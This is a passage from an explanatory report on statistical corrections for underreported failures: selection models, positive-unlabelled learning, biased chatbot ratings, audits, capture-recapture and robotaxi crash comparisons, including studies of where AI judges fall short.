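Their own method avoids this division. It applies to records that count untested patients as healthy, and it assumes that the recorded features include everything that affects both testing and illness. A model is first trained on tested patients and predicts the outcomes of the others. It is then retrained on everyone, with its predictions lowered for untested patients of a kind that doctors usually test. These steps repeat until the results settle.

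Chang and Wiens tried this on 5,301 hospital patients, hiding some diagnoses of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The method's median AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for the best competing method and 0.63 for a model trained on the true diagnoses. On fully simulated data, a model trained only on tested patients did slightly better than the method (0.82 against 0.79), though its accuracy differed more between groups of patients. No version of the method can learn about patients whom doctors never test.

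### Heckman's selection model

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction for cases in which something unrecorded affects both the outcome and the chance of seeing it. It uses two equations. The first describes the outcome, for example the repair cost of a failure:

Y = a + bX + u.

The second describes reporting. An operator enters the cost if

c + dX + gZ + v > 0.

X contains recorded features such as the kind of use. Z is an instrument, which affects reporting but not the cost. The terms u and v stand for everything unrecorded, and the model assumes that together they follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. If operators are embarrassed by expensive failures, u and v are negatively correlated, and the costs they enter are too low on average. The average entered cost is

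a + bX + kλ,

where k is the correlation between u and v times the standard deviation of u. The number λ depends only on the reporting rate. It is close to zero when operators report nearly everything and grows as they report less.

The developer first fits the second equation to all failures to predict how likely an operator is to enter the cost, which gives a value of λ for each failure. The developer then fits the first equation to the entered costs, with λ as an extra feature. The standard method requires X and Z even for failures whose cost is missing, so it can handle missing labels but not withheld records.

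For an invented example, suppose the product logs every failure automatically, but operators have to type in the repair cost. Chance decides which form they see. They enter 10% of costs on a long form and 50% on a one-click form, which makes λ 1.755 and 0.798. The average entered cost is $649 on the long form and $840 on the one-click form. The developer solves

a + 1.755k = 649 and a + 0.798k = 840,

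and finds that k is about −200 and the average cost of all failures is about $1,000.

That figure depends on the assumed bell curve, because operators entered no more than half of the costs on either form. A straight line through the same two averages would reach $1,079 at full reporting and fit the data just as well. Real repair costs may not follow a bell curve, since a few very expensive failures can dominate them.

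Without an instrument such as the two forms, the developer can separate the effect of λ from the effects of X only through the slight curvature of λ, so the estimates tend to be unstable. Versions of the model for yes-or-no outcomes have the same problem.

### Positive and unlabelled cases

Many logs mark a case as a failure if someone complains and otherwise record nothing about the outcome. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods for such data. The "positive" cases here are the reported failures, and the "unlabelled" ones are a mixture of successes and unreported failures. If nobody reports a success as a failure, then for cases with features x

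P(reported | x) = e(x) × P(failure | x),

where e(x) is the reporting rate. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives a short proof.

If the reporting rate is the same for all failures, the developer can correct for withheld failures by training an ordinary model to predict reports and dividing its output by that rate. The model ranks cases correctly even without the division.

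In the running example, the reporting rate differs between routine and hard uses. Suppose the log contains all 10,000 uses, with 120 flagged as failures. Operators have flagged 1% of routine uses and 2% of hard ones, and have reported 21.4% of failures overall. Dividing the flagged rates by 21.4% gives estimated failure rates of 4.7% for routine uses and 9.3% for hard ones, but the true rates are 2% and 20%. The estimated overall rate is correct at 5.6%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the problem.

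The developer also needs to estimate the reporting rate, since few reports can mean few failures or little reporting. Bekker and Davis list assumptions that make this possible. One is that some recognisable group of cases consists entirely of failures. The reporting rate is then the share of that group that operators reported. For example, if the product's own log records 50 fires and operators reported five, the rate is 10%. This works only if operators report fires as often as other failures.

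The assumption that a group always fails gives absurd results when it is false. If the developer assumed that hard uses always fail, the reporting rate would appear to be 2%. Dividing the reported failure rates by 2% would then give a failure rate of 100% for hard uses and 50% for routine ones.

#### When reporting rates vary

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) extends the approach to reporting rates, e, that depend on recorded features. Ordinary weighting fails on this kind of data because nobody labels successes, so there are none to weight. The paper's method instead gives each reported failure a weight of 1 ÷ e and adds a copy, labelled as a success, with the negative weight 1 − 1 ÷ e.

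If operators report 10% of failures, each of the 40 reported failures on hard uses counts as ten failures and minus nine successes. The 1,960 unlabelled hard uses count as successes. The corrected totals are 400 failures and 1,960 − 360 = 1,600 successes, which match the true totals. Underestimating the reporting rate causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. Assuming a rate of 20% would give 200 failures, or 10% of hard uses instead of the correct 20%, whereas assuming 5% would give 800, or 40%.

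If the rates are unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate them together with the failure risks. Starting from initial guesses, the method calculates the chance that each unreported case is a failure:

P(failure | not reported) = f(1 − e) ÷ (1 − fe),

where f is the estimated failure risk. For a hard use with f = 20% and e = 10%, this is 18%. The method then refits both models using these probabilities and repeats the two steps.

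The data alone cannot separate f from e if both can vary freely, so Bekker and colleagues let the reporting rate depend on fewer features than the failure risk. Even then, separating them requires more information about each group with its own reporting rate. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) suggests that every group should contain some cases that are certain to be positive. In the running example, both routine and hard uses would have to include some recognisable, certain failures.

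*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) also estimates both quantities together. Its method matched or beat earlier ones on 20 datasets, but good test results cannot remove the need for such a clue.

Another assumption in the survey by Bekker and Davis is that people report a larger share of positive cases where positives are more common. When this holds, the ranking of risks stays correct. It may hold in medicine, where an illness with clear symptoms is easier to diagnose. The opposite is true in the running example, where hard uses fail more often and operators report a smaller share of those failures.

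#### Comparing groups when the true rate is unknown

Doctors are thought to diagnose about a quarter of cases of intimate partner violence, and the share varies between racial groups. In *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) therefore estimate how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, without estimating how common it is in either. They assume that every diagnosis is correct, that doctors diagnose the same share of cases throughout a group, and that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group.

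The method also works for product failures. In this invented example, both sites have failure rates of 2% on routine uses and 20% on hard ones.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and hard uses | 80% and 20% | 50% and 50% |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 10% |
| Routine uses with a report | 1% | 0.2% |
| Hard uses with a report | 10% | 2% |
| All uses with a report | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| True failure rate | 5.6% | 11% |

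Site A looks 2.5 times as risky as site B in the reports. But at both sites, hard uses produce reports ten times as often as routine ones, so the developer can count the risk of a routine use as 1 and that of a hard use as 10. The average risk is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 at site A and 5.5 at site B, so site B is almost twice as risky, which is correct. The developer still doesn't know either failure rate, because twice as many failures, reported half as often, would produce the same reports.

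If operators at either site hid a larger share of the failures on hard uses, the ratio of ten would be wrong for that site. The developer can check whether a model that gives each site its own pattern fits the reports clearly better. If it does, at least one of the three assumptions is false. This check can miss a false assumption, because operators at both sites might hide failures on hard uses in the same way.

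Shanmugam and Pierson tested the method on real hospital records with simulated illnesses, where some competing methods overestimated the ratio more than fourfold. They then applied it to women admitted to a hospital from its emergency department. Partner violence appeared about twice as common among patients recorded as legally unmarried as among the others. Earlier research also suggests a higher rate among unmarried women, but nobody knows the true ratio for these patients.

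If the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common, the method still correctly identifies which group that is but underestimates the difference in prevalence. Doctors could treat the estimated difference as a minimum.

### Estimating quality from chatbot ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), of Cisco, compared several corrections on chatbot ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They used 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as good. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics and left out those that fitted none, which removed about half of the responses. Of all the responses, 62.5% were good.

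In the simulation, users rated only some responses. Within each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users gave a rating, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to do so. The main correction was a hierarchical model, which estimates quality for each topic but pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall pattern. Some versions also used informative priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the data can partly override.

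| Method | Estimated share of good responses | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the ratings | 26.2% | 36 |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 37.9% | 25 |
| Hierarchical model with one response rate per topic | 36.4% | 26 |
| Separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 22 |
| Separate rates in each topic, with weak priors | 30.0% | 33 |
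| Single model without topics | 37.1% | 25 |
| Separate rates in each topic, with informative priors | 54.8% | 8 |

Weighting failed for the same reason as in the running example. It corrected for topics where users rarely gave ratings, but not for the difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users gave ratings within a topic.

The more elaborate models with weak priors also failed, because each topic provides two useful counts for three unknowns. Given the number of conversations, the developer can count positive and negative ratings. The unknowns are the share of good responses and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Suppose 1,000 conversations on a topic produce 60 positive and 60 negative ratings. All of these explanations fit exactly:

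| Good responses | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 24% |
| 60% | 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 12% | 12% |
| 30% | 20% | 8.6% |

The successful model used priors to choose among such explanations. The priors were that about 7% of satisfied users give a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to give one, with a fairly wide margin around both numbers. The model's 95% interval contained the true quality in all 50 repetitions of the simulation. However, the interval was typically 40 percentage points wide, so it would rarely show whether an update had improved the chatbot.

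When the researchers made both groups of users equally likely to respond, the model with informative priors was wrong by 12.5 points, because it corrected for a difference that did not exist. Simple weighting was wrong by only 0.2 points.

The priors would move the estimate further from the true value if dissatisfied users gave ratings less often than satisfied ones. Suppose 80% of 1,000 responses are good, and 10% of satisfied users but only 4% of dissatisfied users give a rating. The developer receives 80 positive and 8 negative ratings, so the raw average is 91%. Assuming that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to give a rating changes the odds of a good response from 10 to 1 to 25 to 1 and raises the estimate to 96%. Operators who hide failures, such as the hospital staff and army officers described earlier, could produce data like this.

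Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can set the priors from the ratings on its dashboard, without knowing the true quality. But converting rating counts into response rates requires a guess at the quality, and they suggest 50%. In their example, there are twice as many negative ratings as positive ones. If the true quality is between 30% and 70%, dissatisfied users are between 0.9 and 4.7 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, so the ratings alone don't show which group responds more. If the true quality is 90%, dissatisfied users are 18 times as likely to respond.

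A model can predict ratings well and still be wrong about quality. On a standard test of predicting held-out data, the model with informative priors scored only slightly better than the basic hierarchical model, whose quality estimate was off by 26 points. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore recommend testing corrections on data with known quality rather than relying on predictive accuracy. Their simulation assumes that users who respond always judge correctly, so it does not cover a traveller who praises a chatbot for a booking it never made.

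### Training a reward model on copied answers

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on user actions such as copying an answer. A user who copies an answer presumably likes it, but a user who doesn't copy it may like it too. People often copy useful facts but rarely friendly conversation. The paper's method, ImplicitRM, divides cases into four groups by whether the user likes the answer and whether the user is inclined to act.

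| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Dislikes the answer | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Only the first group is visible. For every uncopied answer, the method estimates the probability that it belongs to each of the other three groups. It uses one model for the chance that the user likes the answer and another for the chance that the user is inclined to act. The method then updates both models using these probabilities and repeats the process.

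Suppose the current estimate is that 60% of users like a certain kind of answer. If the answer is a fact, and 90% of users are inclined to copy facts they like, an uncopied one has a 0.6 × 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 13% chance of having been liked, so it counts mostly as a failure. If the answer is a joke, and only 5% are inclined to copy jokes they like, the chance is 59%, barely below the original estimate, so not copying it is very weak evidence of failure. Bekker and colleagues use the same formula for unreported positive cases.

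Wang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with known preferences, which they used to simulate copying. The table shows R², the share of the variation in true preferences that each reward model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
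| Doubly robust estimation | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting and doubly robust estimation sometimes did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their own adaptation of the methods, which still counted uncopied answers as disliked. ImplicitRM beat the best alternative by a modest three to five hundredths.

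The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 responded safely to 84% of the requests in the HarmBench test when trained with the uncorrected reward model, and to 93% when trained with ImplicitRM. On two other safety tests, the share rose from 90% to 97% and from 77% to 88%. Another language model judged the responses.

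The method assumes that, for answers with the same recorded features, liking an answer is unrelated to being inclined to act. It also faces the problem that Bekker and colleagues identified, because the data show only how often users copy each kind of answer, which is the product of the probability of liking it and the probability of being inclined to act. Swapping the two models' estimates would fit the data equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are already correct.

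Their simulation may also have been an easier test than real use. As they describe it, users who liked an answer were always inclined to copy it, and the researchers then hid copies at random to reach a chosen rate. The chance of copying a liked answer therefore doesn't seem to have depended on the topic, although the method is meant to handle cases where it does.

ImplicitRM assumes that a user who copies an answer is always satisfied with it. If a traveller copied a false booking confirmation into a calendar, this would train the reward model to rate the answer as good. The method corrects for satisfied users who give no sign of it, but it cannot detect a failure that the user mistook for a success.

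### Choosing a correction

The right method depends on why cases are missing and on what the developer can find out from other sources.

| What is missing | Suitable method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, for reasons that are all in the data | Weighting or doubly robust estimation | Some recorded outcomes for every kind of case |
| Outcomes, partly for unrecorded reasons | Heckman's model | Something that affects reporting but not the outcome, and a roughly bell-shaped distribution |
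| Labels for a constant share of failures | Dividing by the reporting rate | That rate |
| Labels for failures, at rates that vary by kind of case | Weighting with negative copies | The rate for each kind |
| Labels for failures, at unknown rates that differ only between groups | The method of Shanmugam and Pierson, for comparisons only | The same risk for similar cases in every group |
| Ratings from satisfied and dissatisfied users, at different rates | A hierarchical model with informative priors | Good evidence of which group responds more, and by how much |
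| Whole records of failures | Weighting by outcome | The reporting rate for each kind of failure |
| Every failure of a certain kind | None of these | Another source of data |

A developer who suspects that operators hide failures should not rely on a correction that uses only recorded features. In the running example, weighting and doubly robust estimation based on those features both give 1.3%. Weighting by outcome gives the true 5.6%, but it needs the reporting rates (50% and 10% in this example), which the developer has to measure independently. If the developer can't measure them, reporting bounds or the results for a range of plausible rates is safer than reporting a single corrected figure.

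## Checking reports against audits, recorders and second sources

A developer can measure operators' reporting rates only by finding out what happened in some cases without relying on the operators' reports.

### Audit samples

In an audit sample, the developer picks uses at random and independently determines each outcome, for example by watching video or inspecting the product. The researchers who searched hospital charts for unreported harm did something similar.

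Suppose the developer in the running example audits 200 of the 10,000 uses. About 11 will turn out to be failures, which puts the estimated failure rate near the true 5.6%. The standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.056 × 0.944 ÷ 200) = 1.6 percentage points.

With 11 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 10%. The operators' 9,560 records give a much narrower interval, but around the wrong figure of 1.3%. If the true rate were 1.3%, fewer than one in 10,000 audits of 200 uses would find 11 or more failures.

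The developer has to draw the sample from a list of all uses, such as billing data, because a random sample of the operators' records would reproduce their 1.3%. Operators also shouldn't learn which uses the developer will audit until they have filed their reports, or they may report those uses more carefully than the rest.

The developer can also estimate the reporting rate from the audit. Looking up each of the 11 failures in the records would find about two of them, but a rate based on 11 cases could lie between 2% and 52%. Dividing the 120 recorded failures by the estimated total is more precise. Eleven failures in 200 uses imply 550 in 10,000, so the reporting rate is about 22%, with a range from 12% to 39%. This assumes that all 120 recorded failures are genuine. The developer can then use the measured rates to weight the full records.

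A purely random audit includes only about 40 hard uses, which is too few to measure their failure rate well. The developer can instead audit equal numbers of routine and hard uses, then combine the two failure rates, weighting routine uses at 80% and hard uses at 20% to match their true shares.

| | 200 uses at random | 100 routine and 100 hard uses |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found, on average | 11 | 22 |
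| Standard error for routine uses | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error for hard uses | 6.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error for all uses | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

Audits must be more targeted than this to find very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 uses, an audit of 200 uses has about a 2% chance of including one. Finding no failures in 200 uses rules out only failure rates above about 1.5%.

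The developer can look for a sign that often accompanies failure, such as the automatic restarts in the earlier example. Restarts followed 320 of the 2,000 hard uses, and 240 of those 320 were failures. If the developer audits 50 hard uses with a restart and 50 without, the audit will find about 42 failures, compared with 20 in a random 100. The failure rates in the two groups are 75% and 9.5%, and weighting them by the size of each group gives the correct overall rate:

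0.16 × 75% + 0.84 × 9.5% = 20%.

This estimate is right even if operators are more likely to report failures that cause a restart, though that would invalidate the shadow-variable calculation. The developer still can't leave out the uses without a restart, because they include 160 of the 400 failures.

An audit in Zimbabwe's male circumcision programme suggests how much routine reports can miss. *Trust but verify* compares the forms that six sites filled in between October and December 2016. The sites' monthly returns listed seven adverse events, but the national health database contained only one. Reviews of new patients then found adverse events more often than the routine reports had. If adverse events were as common in the previous three years as during those reviews, the average review rate of 4.62% implies that about 3,000 went unidentified at these sites. On the same assumption, a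 calculation from the sites' own rates gives 3,431, with a 95% interval from 1,483 to 8,070.

### When operators do not answer the audit

Operators who withhold reports may also refuse to help with an audit. Suppose an audit samples 200 uses, 11 of which failed, and operators provide no evidence for 5 of the failures and 10 of the successes. The developer sees 6 failures in 185 uses, or 3.2%, when the sample's true failure rate is 5.5%. Replacing the 15 missing uses with others from more cooperative operators would restore the sample size but not remove the error.

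The developer should report worst-case bounds instead, which here run from 3% to 10.5% before allowing for random error. Any remaining budget is best spent on those 15 uses, for example by visiting the sites.

The way an auditor asks can greatly affect how many people answer. NASA once surveyed randomly selected airline pilots about safety events, and 81% of those it contacted by telephone took part. When it invited 1,000 pilots to answer over the internet, 128 (about 13%) did.

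Refusals cause a different problem when a model chooses which cases people should label, an approach called active learning. The model typically selects the cases it predicts with the least confidence. Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023) simulated many unanswered requests in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*. When refusals were spread evenly over the data, the models still improved. When refusals clustered in one region, where a request had a one in 1,000 chance of an answer, some models stopped improving and others got worse as they collected more labels. A model can get stuck selecting cases from a region where nobody answers, because its predictions there stay uncertain.

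Robinson and colleagues propose multiplying the value of each label by an optimistic estimate of the chance of getting it. This helped in most of their tests. In a simulation with data from the shopping site Taobao, the model received a label (whether a click led to a purchase) only if the user clicked, and the correction raised the AUROC by up to 10%. But on one artificial dataset the correction made the model worse, because the model learned a rule that was valid only where people answered.

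A developer looking for hidden failures should be wary of this correction, since it directs questions to the operators most willing to answer. Robinson and colleagues also leave aside non-response that depends on unrecorded facts, such as when an operator refuses to answer because the use failed.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

A developer who cannot afford an audit may still have two separate lists of failures. Suppose staff report 120 failures, an automatic recorder catches 280, and 60 are on both lists. The recorder has caught half of the failures that staff reported. If it also caught half of all the other failures, the total is

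120 × 280 ÷ 60 = 560.

This method is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many fish in the next catch have marks. In the running example, the two lists contain 340 different failures, and the method implies that another 220 are on neither. Allowing only for chance variation, the estimated range for the total is about 470 to 650.

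The estimate is correct here even though staff report failures selectively, because the recorder catches half of the failures on both routine and hard uses. Only one of the two lists therefore has to be equally likely to include each failure, as long as neither list affects the other.

The estimate is too low if the same conspicuous failures tend to appear on both lists. Suppose the recorder still catches 280 failures but is also better at detecting those that occur during routine uses.

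| | Routine uses | Hard uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Caught by the recorder | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| On both lists | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| Estimated failures | 160 | 400 | 400 |

The estimate from the totals is now 400, which is 160 too low. The developer can fix this by calculating each kind of use separately and adding the results (160 + 400 = 560). But if the failures were conspicuous for a reason nobody recorded, such as a loud noise, the developer could not separate them and would have only the estimate of 400.

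The opposite error occurs if staff mainly write up failures they think the recorder missed. With an overlap of 30, the estimate would be 1,120. The estimate also excludes failures that neither staff nor the recorder can detect, such as silent data errors.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency*, a French study, applies the method to two sources of data on kidney injuries caused by drugs. The researchers estimate that a group of patients they had assembled included 75% of cases, while the national database of reported drug reactions contained only 6.1%. If the two sources were independent, about 23% of cases were in neither. But doctors who recognise that a drug has damaged a patient's kidneys may be more likely both to note it in the patient's file and to report it. In that case the true total is higher than estimated, and the database's share is below 6.1%.

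The two lists also have to cover the same kind of event. In the Dutch hospital study by Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, only 16 patients had a report about the adverse event itself. Applying the formula to the 441 harmed patients and the 348 with any report would give 441 × 348 ÷ 16, or about 9,600 harmed patients, which is more than the number of charts reviewed. The overlap is small mainly because most reports were about something other than the adverse event.

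### Automatic recorders

Airlines have both automatic recordings and voluntary reports. Flight-data monitoring programmes analyse recorded data, such as an aircraft's speed and height, and pick out flights that exceeded set limits. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) also describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

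A recorder can show that an aircraft approached the runway too fast, even if the pilots are unwilling to report it. The flight data would not show that the crew misheard an instruction, but a pilot's report can explain this. An airline with both sources could calculate what share of its recorded fast approaches the pilots reported.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had less opportunity to make this comparison. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, airlines typically briefed the FAA on trends in their flight data without handing over the data. Pilots' reports, however, were usually reviewed by a committee that included an FAA inspector. The agency could therefore read what pilots chose to disclose but relied on the airline's summaries of the recorder data.

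Operators can also avoid being recorded, as employees do when they use personal chatbot accounts for work. Others fail to start the recording, as most of the Patriot crews did. A recorder is more useful if it starts automatically, sends its data to someone other than the operator and logs its own interruptions.

A crash can also be left out of an automated system's record if the system hands control to a person just before impact. The US reporting rule for automated vehicles therefore covers crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*.

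### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial crashes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. Comparing the two counts directly therefore makes robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo corrected for this by adjusting the human crash rates upward to account for unreported crashes.

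They took their correction factors from *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* by Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), a US government study. It estimates that police are not told about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. Dividing the reported counts by the share of crashes reported multiplies injury crashes by about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.68) and property-damage crashes by 2.5 (1 ÷ 0.4).

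The table shows how the results for Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. Rates are vehicles in crashes per million miles.

| Crashes compared | Human rate | Waymo rate | Waymo ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, police count | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Injury, corrected police count | 2.80 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Any damage in San Francisco, corrected police count | 10.5 | 16.5 | 1.57 |
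| Any damage in San Francisco, human ride-hailing cars with sensors | 64.9 | 19.4 | 0.30 |

Waymo's injury rate is much lower than that of human drivers with or without the correction, but it is based on only three crashes. For minor crashes in San Francisco, Waymo looks either 57% worse or 70% better, depending on the source of the human rate. The sensor study may overstate the human rate because it includes some events without damage, such as hitting a kerb. The corrected police count may understate it because California's police data contain unusually few minor crashes.

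The correction for minor crashes is uncertain. Kusano and colleagues cite another study that found 84% of property-damage crashes go unreported, not 60%, which would multiply the police count by more than six instead of 2.5. Waymo's safety page gives the share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The company no longer displays comparisons with all police-reported crashes on that page, citing the underreporting of minor crashes in California (Waymo, 2025), but the results can still be downloaded.

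Waymo now has far more injury data, covering 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the 32% correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. That advantage would disappear only if Waymo had left out about three quarters of its own injury crashes. Waymo must by law report all such crashes and considers it highly unlikely that any are missing.

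Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would probably not have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police.

Without this step, Waymo would look worse than human drivers. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million for humans. Teoh and colleagues kept 64 of the 372 as serious enough to report, which gives a rate of 1.28 per million, 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 they were more certain about would put Waymo 88% below the human rate. Waymo would match human drivers if about 203 of the 372 crashes, or 55%, were serious enough to report.

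That leaves considerable room for misjudgement, although the result varies between cities. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, based on few crashes. Injury comparisons also favour Waymo because nearly half of its cars in these 64 crashes were empty, which is unrelated to reporting.

### Can an AI judge supply missing labels?

Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become unsustainable as robotaxi fleets grow. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. On a similar set of crashes, the model classified 26.8% as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in Teoh and colleagues' study. But when Jang changed details that the model had been instructed to ignore, such as the company name, its answer changed in 18% of cases.

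An AI judge can't recover facts that the operator left out. Of 112 crashes in which the form recorded that an airbag had inflated, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to the police. None of the descriptions of those 20 crashes mentioned the airbag. In another 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the robotaxi had hit the other vehicle, but the model reached the same conclusion in only 7. Jang suggests that the companies' descriptions of the crashes influenced the model.

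Complete transcripts don't solve the problem either. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether an AI judge would recognise improvements that users had asked for. They collected chatbot conversations in which a user had criticised an answer, then had a language model rewrite the answer twice, once with the criticism and once without. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions without seeing the criticism.

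The researchers focused on cases in which only the version written with the criticism fixed the user's complaint. The judge preferred the fixed version in 34% of 215 cases when a large model wrote the answers, and in 54% of 274 cases when a smaller model did. A developer who used these verdicts as labels would often reward the answer that still contained the fault.

These percentages are uncertain because an AI judge also decided which answers had fixed the complaint. On the real conversations, it agreed only weakly with a human, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they planted errors in good answers, so they knew exactly what needed fixing. In that test, agreement with a human rose to 0.81, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the large model and 81% for the small one.

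When the original answer and the damaged one differed only in the planted errors, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It had more trouble after both versions had been rewritten, apparently because it gave too much weight to style. Models were also worse at judging errors that they could not fix themselves. In one test, a model's accuracy was 88% on problems it could solve without the user's help and 72% on those it could not. An AI judge is therefore likely to be least reliable on the failures where a developer most needs a user's report.

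A mediocre judge can still help a developer decide what to audit. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the failures in the running example and 5% of the successes. It will flag 808 uses, of which 336 are failures, so an audit of 100 flagged uses would find about 42 failures, compared with 5 or 6 in a random 100. As with restarts, the developer would also have to audit some of the unflagged uses, which contain the other 224 failures. Treating every flag as a failure would mislabel 472 successful uses and put the failure rate at 8.1%.

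### Warning signs

Some patterns in the records suggest that operators are withholding failures, but each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A busy site reports no failures | Its uses are easy | A random sample of its uses |
| Reports fall sharply before a major decision | A repair worked, or the reporting rules changed | Whether repair bills or restarts also fell |
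| Severe failures are common but minor ones are rare | The work is dangerous, or the rules exempt minor failures | The same ratio at similar sites |
| The recorder was often off when something failed | One fault caused both | The recorder's log of its own interruptions |
| Reports of different events share the same wording | Staff use a template | Whether times and measurements also match |

A site with no reports is suspicious only if it is busy enough that some would be expected. In the running example, about 1.2% of uses lead to a recorded failure. A site with 50 uses would have no recorded failures more than half the time, even if its staff were as likely to report a failure as staff elsewhere. A site with 500 uses would have none about one time in 400. One of the six Zimbabwean sites had no adverse events on any form for three months. It was also the only site whose forms all agreed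 with each other, so an auditor who looked only for inconsistencies would have considered its records the best.

The ratio of severe to minor failures can reveal gaps in official data. In figures collected by Teoh and colleagues, 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in San Francisco involved injuries, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Either San Francisco's crashes are more harmful or more of its minor ones are missing from the data. California requires drivers to report damage above $1,000, while Arizona's threshold was $300, which could explain some of the difference. But Texas has the same threshold as California, and the share in Austin was 41%, so the threshold probably doesn't explain all of it.

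A change in reporting rules can look like a change in safety. In June 2025, US regulators raised the damage threshold for reporting robotaxi crashes, so reports of minor crashes could fall even if robotaxis crash as often as before. An analyst can compare the two periods fairly by applying the new threshold to the older crashes, as long as the earlier reports describe the damage in enough detail.

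## Making it safer and easier to report failures

An audit can show how many failures operators leave out. To get them to report more, a developer or regulator has to change what operators gain and lose by reporting.

Suppose an operator has noticed a failure. Let b be the benefit of reporting it, such as getting a repair, c the cost of the time it takes, and p the punishment for the failure. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the failure if the operator hides it, and q the total punishment in that case. An operator who cares only about these things will report the failure if

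b − c − p > −d × q.

Suppose a repair is worth $30 to the operator, the form takes $20 worth of their time and the punishment is $100. Reporting leaves the operator $90 worse off. If a hidden failure has a 10% chance of being discovered and discovery costs the operator $500, hiding it costs only $50 on average. The operator would still hide the failure if the form took no time, because reporting would cost $70. They would report it if the punishment were dropped or if the chance of discovery rose to 20%.

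For a minor failure that carries no punishment, the form may be the only obstacle, as it was for soldiers who skipped storyboards.

### When silence looks like bad news

Economists have studied when people voluntarily disclose bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes of apples who cannot lie about the number of apples but can leave the box unlabelled. If buyers know the seller has counted the apples, they will assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would gain by saying so. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

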